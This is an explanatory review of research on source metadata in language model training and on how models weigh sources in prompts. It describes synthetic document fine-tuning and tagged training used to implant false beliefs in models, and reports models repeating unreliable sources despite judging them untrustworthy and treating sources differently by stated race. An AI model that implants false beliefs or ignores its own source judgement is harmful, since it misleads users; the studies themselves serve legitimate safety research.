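*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) measured the benefit of adding full web addresses to training documents. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the average score on nine tasks of a model trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a document's quality, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training.

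*Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained quality scores sped up training as much as web addresses did. Combining the two was no better than using either alone, and coarse labels still had no effect. The amount of detail therefore seems to matter more than whether the label names a source. These studies measure general ability. They don't test whether a model is less likely to absorb a false statement from an unreliable site, so the faster training isn't evidence that models learn which sites to believe.

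Labels can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, in which the researchers controlled what each label revealed about the text. Training with labels helped when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer what a label would have revealed, and hurt when the prompt was too short.

Suppose every document in a corpus has a country label, and dates put the month first in American documents and the day first in British ones. A model that always sees the label gets less practice at inferring the country from the text. It can probably still infer it from a long letter. But a prompt containing only "04/05" gives no indication of the country, and the model may do worse on it than one that has learned from unlabelled text which order is more common overall.

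*URLs Help, Topics Guide* tested its models with five worked examples before each question, so the prompts were fairly long and gave the models plenty to infer from. The speed-up it found from web addresses could be smaller for short questions.

### Recalling the document

If a language model could name the document behind an answer, a reader could check whether a figure in that answer was measured or modelled. To do this, the model would have to retain the document's label along with the fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a 1.1-billion-parameter model to do so.

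One experiment used 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it. The model first trained on all the documents with their identifiers. It then practised answering questions about half of the documents and citing the source. The test questions covered the other half, so the model had to recall identifiers it had never practised citing.

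When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the right source in the test. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole instead of to the individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those, or about 42% of all questions.

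Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A method that needed less computation put the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This produced reasonable citations and harmed the prediction of ordinary text less. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Without these copies, it failed to link the identifier to the separate facts.

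Putting the identifier at the start made the answers themselves less accurate, probably because the model came to rely on one when recalling a fact. Metadata conditioning guards against this kind of dependence by leaving web addresses out of the final phase of training.

Every fact in the experiment appeared in exactly one document, whereas a real corpus may contain the same temperature or inflation rate thousands of times. Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the method to sources that developers already consider reliable. That would reduce costs but leave the doubtful figures without identifiers.

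### Documents marked as false

The most direct label is a statement that the document is untrue. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such warnings with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a language model to treat a false claim as true. The training data are thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents, written by another model, that present the claim as fact. One of the 24 claims tested was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is about 350 °F).

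The model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, normally trained on 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. It typically began to agree with the false claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. After training on the cake documents, for instance, the model wrote 450 °F into recipes.

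They then put a warning at the top of every document, describing it as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings reduced the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. More conspicuous warnings, including one that attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily recognised the warning.

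The training objective probably explains this. Predicting "450" in these documents improves the model's score whether or not the documents are true. The model could learn to predict 450 only after a warning, but it could also learn that cakes bake at 450 °F. Little in the training data penalises the second solution, because ordinary web pages rarely mention oven temperatures. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, by contrast, training on the answered questions rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently.

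Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did prevent the model from believing false claims. They replaced the documents with conversations and began each one by telling the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer accepted the claims. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked only partly. They suggest that pretending lets the model learn a false claim as part of a role, separately from what it normally treats as true, but they haven't shown that this happens inside the model.

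Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent credibility of the source by attributing the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The model absorbed the claims equally well in each case. Belief weakened somewhat only when they replaced technical language with everyday language, but that changed much more than the text's apparent authority.

This result limits how far implicit meta-learning extends to realistic text. A 70-billion-parameter model has presumably seen many well-known institutions in its training data, but it showed no tendency to learn more from them here. The result is still compatible with Berglund and colleagues' because all the documents about a claim agreed in this experiment, whereas in theirs the two outlets disagreed and the model had evidence about which was usually right.

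Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, deliberately taught a model what a label means. Each training document took a claim for granted, and a tag before the document stated that claim. The documents covered thousands of false claims, as well as true ones so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant tag, which taught it to answer normally in those cases.

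They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model simple questions about them. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. The original 8-billion-parameter model did this in 9% of cases. Training on 100 claims raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rate was lower for claims from two public datasets.

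The tag seems to have kept the false claims somewhat separate from the rest of the model's knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger compared their model with others trained in the usual way on 10,000 untagged documents about a single false claim. Those models became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of this ability. The tagged training also differed by including the ordinary instructions, so the result can't be attributed to the tag alone.

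The beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single claim. The model gave them up more often when a user questioned its answer twice. It had particular trouble with claims about events after its original training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt instead of presenting as its own knowledge.

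## How language models weigh sources they read in a prompt

A language model may be able to use a source label when it answers, even if it learned nothing from such labels in training. Suppose an assistant searches the web and finds two figures for the same month's rent increase, one from a survey and one that an agency carried forward. Both figures go into the *prompt*, the text a trained model reads before it answers, and a description of each can be included. The model could weigh the figures by the reputation of their sources, by how often each source has been right before, or by the method that produced them. Of these three, researchers have studied reputation the most and method the least.

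### An encyclopedia against an anonymous forum

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models have basic media literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy texts. They gave every document a matching web address, and in every prompt they told the model being tested to judge its sources and discard untrustworthy ones.

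The table shows how often five models failed when the bad source was 4chan, an anonymous and unmoderated forum. In the first task, only the forum post answered the question, and the correct response was "I don't know." In the second, a *Britannica* article gave a slightly different figure from the post. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from both documents, and failed if it used information found only in the post.

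| Model | Only the forum post | Conflicting figures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When the encyclopedia and the forum post gave conflicting figures, OpenAI's o3 gave the encyclopedia's almost every time, so it could tell the sources apart. But it nearly always repeated the forum's figure when it had no other, and it used the post in 41% of its summaries. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, sometimes failed to apply its own judgement of a source. In one case it wrote in its working notes that a fan-fiction story was not a factual source, then named a grant programme in its summary that existed only in the story.

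Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the problem to pretraining. Models learn from a mass of documents without metadata, so if they learn to tell sources apart at all, they have to do it mainly from superficial features of style. Results on real news fit this explanation. The researchers took 413 pairs of articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. Both articles read like news, and GPT-4o failed 29% of the time, compared with 20% on the invented documents. (Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time, but mostly by answering "I don't know".)

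However, each invented document had both a distinctive style and a web address, so the test can't show which of the two the models used. Other researchers have kept the text the same and changed only the name of the source.

### The same text under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but different source names. The models ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1-Mini. The larger ones had strong preferences among the sources, and their rankings largely agreed. Preferences also depended on the subject. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision.

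The models also chose among real news articles, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article for each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Asking for a specific quality worked better. In a task about choosing an online seller, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48% to 70%. Telling models to prefer measured figures might therefore work better than telling them to disregard where figures came from, although nobody has tested this.

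Wording affected how much weight models gave a credential. They treated a source "established in" a given year differently from one described by its age in years, though both give the same information. By analogy, models might weigh a wage labeled "imputed" differently from the same wage labeled "copied from a similar respondent."

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, also used invented sources to exclude the effect of real reputations. They showed 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, organisation or product, each attributed to one of these sources. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. This is a concern for model-derived data because one reanalysis or imputed series may appear on many websites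 without any new evidence. A fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

Models therefore use cues besides style. They must have learned something about kinds of sources from text that mentions those sources, even if nobody labelled the documents.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgement

A preference for well-known names is useful only if those names are also more reliable. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark, Learn2Discern, to test this. A model first answers a numerical question, then answers it again after reading a prompt that attributes a particular figure to a named news site. The figure is the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Published reliability ratings exist for all 132 sites.

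Across 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved its answer was only 0.02 to 0.06. On average, the models responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity, though that effect was also small. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

The correlation mixes questions about populations in the millions with questions about percentages, which could hide a small effect. A fairer comparison holds the question and the error fixed and measures how often the model moved further for the more reliable site. The result was 51% or 52%, where chance is 50%. Cases where the model moved equally far for both sites count as half, so if there were many, its preference in the remaining cases was somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

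Ashkinaze and colleagues then tested separately whether the models misjudged a site's reliability and whether they failed to act on their own judgement. In one version, the prompt told the model to rate the site's reliability first and to change its answer more for reliable sites. The models judged reliability moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41 between their ratings and the published ones. They followed their own ratings only partly, even when told to, with a correlation of 0.46 between those ratings and their changes of answer. With both failures combined, the correlation between their changes of answer and the published ratings was 0.09.

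The paper pairs sites and figures at random, so a reliable site is as likely as a poor one to give a false answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether models follow the sensible rule of trusting reliable sites more, even though a model that ignored site names would be just as accurate here. The benchmark also treats World Bank statistics as the truth, but some of them, such as maternal mortality ratios, are modelled estimates, and it does not separate modelled series from reported ones.

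### Learning from a track record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can use the earlier answers of several other models, called peers, to learn which of them to rely on. The prompt contained five past questions with the peers' answers, followed by a new question and the peers' new answers.

Researchers first trained two models with about three billion parameters each, using one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong. For the test, they swapped the roles, so the peer with the good record now gave the wrong answer. Accuracy on maths and coding questions changed by between −11 and +8 points, whereas a model that relied on the record should have done much worse. The models were mostly responding to the content of the new answers. Accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points when both peers were wrong, so the models also depended heavily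 on their peers.

Zhou and colleagues propose splitting the task into two steps. The model first receives only the history and writes an assessment of each peer's reliability. It then receives the new question, the new answers and its assessment, but not the history. This prevents a persuasive new answer from influencing the assessment.

The researchers tested the method on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with one peer that was always right and three that gave plausible wrong answers. On 90 general-knowledge questions, when the peers gave answers without explanations, accuracy was 3 to 13 points higher with a history than without one. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 40 science questions rose from 90% to 100%, a gain of four questions. The benefit was less consistent when the peers were ordinary models making honest mistakes. When the researchers swapped the roles again, the accuracy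 of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. The drop confirms that the model was now using the record, and it shows the danger of relying on a source whose quality has changed.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, examined how far models extend a source's good record. Six models read a log of 20 river forecasts by two villagers in an invented village. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. With no other information, the probability that a new forecast is right is about 90% for the first villager and 50% for the second, a difference of 40 points. The gap between the probabilities each model gave the two villagers' forecasts ranged from 15.5 points for Llama 3.3 to 41.1 for Qwen3.5.

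Guan then had the villagers explain other events. For natural explanations, such as a fever that started in the goat pens, five models still gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more, but Llama gave him only 3 more. For spiritual explanations of the same events, such as spirits sending the fever, the difference was between −0.1 and 5.8 points in all six models.

This may be partly because the models rated spiritual explanations close to zero from the start, which left little room for a difference. Guan checked this by telling the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone accepts spirits. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models that had extended the record, and closed in Qwen.

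It is sensible to count a source's record only toward related claims. ERA5's good record on upper-air temperature, for instance, is little evidence of how accurate its rainfall is. But a record of forecasting a river is also little evidence of accuracy about goat pens, so it's unclear how large the differences for natural explanations should have been.

### What a stated method changes

Guan also varied what the better forecaster said about his method. The forecaster said he read a marked post in the water every morning, had an intuitive sense of the river, or learned from a river spirit. His record was the same in each version. The table shows how many more points the models gave his natural explanations than the other villager's.

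| Model | Measuring post | River spirit | Intuition | No method given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9 | 7.9 | not reported | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | −4.7 | 5.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.2 | −13.1 | −0.3 | 3.3 |

All six models gave the forecaster less weight when he credited a spirit than when he credited a measuring post, so they responded to method. But in four models, the difference was smaller with the measuring post than with no method at all, so they didn't treat measurement simply as a mark of quality. One explanation is that being able to read a measuring post is no reason to believe the forecaster about goats. The experiment used only eight pairs of explanations, and the intuition column rests on one response per prompt, so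 small differences mean little.

Three other studies vary how a source obtained its information, or how reliable it is, in ways that bear on this:

- Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same sentence either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hearsay moved their probability estimates in the expected direction by 2.0 to 8.9 points less. This is the only one of these tests to include models from late 2026.
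- Turkish has a kind of origin label in its grammar, with one past-tense ending for direct evidence and another for inference or hearsay. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, found that native speakers used the direct ending more after a trustworthy source (68%) than after an untrustworthy one (52%). Among ten language models, the shift was usually weak or unstable, and in one it was significantly reversed. A model that summarises a document could therefore lose a distinction that a human writer would keep.
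- In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave a source's reliability as 0.8. When the model used the source, it treated the reliability as 0.81 if the prompt described the source as white and 0.85 if it described the source as Black, so it could apply a stated error rate fairly accurately. But it declined to use the source 9% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second.

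Models can also judge research methods when asked. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models rated the strength of evidence in cancer research papers much as experts did. As with news sites, a model that can rate sources well won't necessarily use those ratings when two papers disagree. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) comes closer to testing this, with a benchmark of conflicting medical studies that differ in type, size and risk of bias. However, it compares whole studies rather than single figures with known errors.

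### A test for measured and modelled numbers

No published experiment appears to have given language models conflicting numbers described as measured, imputed, simulated or taken from a reanalysis. Researchers could base one on the noon temperature example.

The prompt would give two estimates of the average temperature over a grid square around an invented town, 20 °C from a weather forecast and 24 °C from a thermometer. It would state the typical error of each as an estimate of that average, and say that the errors are independent and unbiased. The model would then give a single best estimate. Different ways of weighing the figures lead to different answers:

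| Forecast (error) | Thermometer (error) | Ignoring the descriptions | Always choosing the measurement | Using the stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C (1.5 K) | 24 °C (2 K) | 22 °C | 24 °C | 21.44 °C |
| 20 °C (2 K) | 24 °C (1.5 K) | 22 °C | 24 °C | 22.56 °C |
| 24 °C (1.5 K) | 20 °C (2 K) | 22 °C | 20 °C | 22.56 °C |

Leaving out the errors would show the effect of the wording alone. Researchers could describe the same figure as measured in one prompt and as imputed, simulated or reanalysed in others. There would be no correct answer without the errors, but the weights would show how much the model relies on each method. Researchers could compare this reliance with the methods' real error rates in an anchor sample. They should also ask the model separately which figure is likely to be more accurate. As in Learn2Discern, this would distinguish a model that misjudges a method from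 one whose weights don't match its own judgement.

To test whether the model learns from a track record, the prompt could replace the stated errors with 20 past cases in which a more accurate instrument had established the true value. The prompt could also show that the forecast is 1 K too cold on average. The model should then raise the forecast to 21 °C before weighing it, which gives a combined estimate of 22.08 °C.

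Another version would add a second website that repeats the 20 °C forecast. The best answer would still be 21.44 °C, because the repeat adds no information. A model that counted the repeat as an independent forecast would answer 20.88 °C.

The labels should also appear in the forms that data producers use. A downloaded file may contain only a column of numbers and a column of status codes, where "I" means imputed, and a model may not respond to that letter as it does to a sentence saying the value was imputed.
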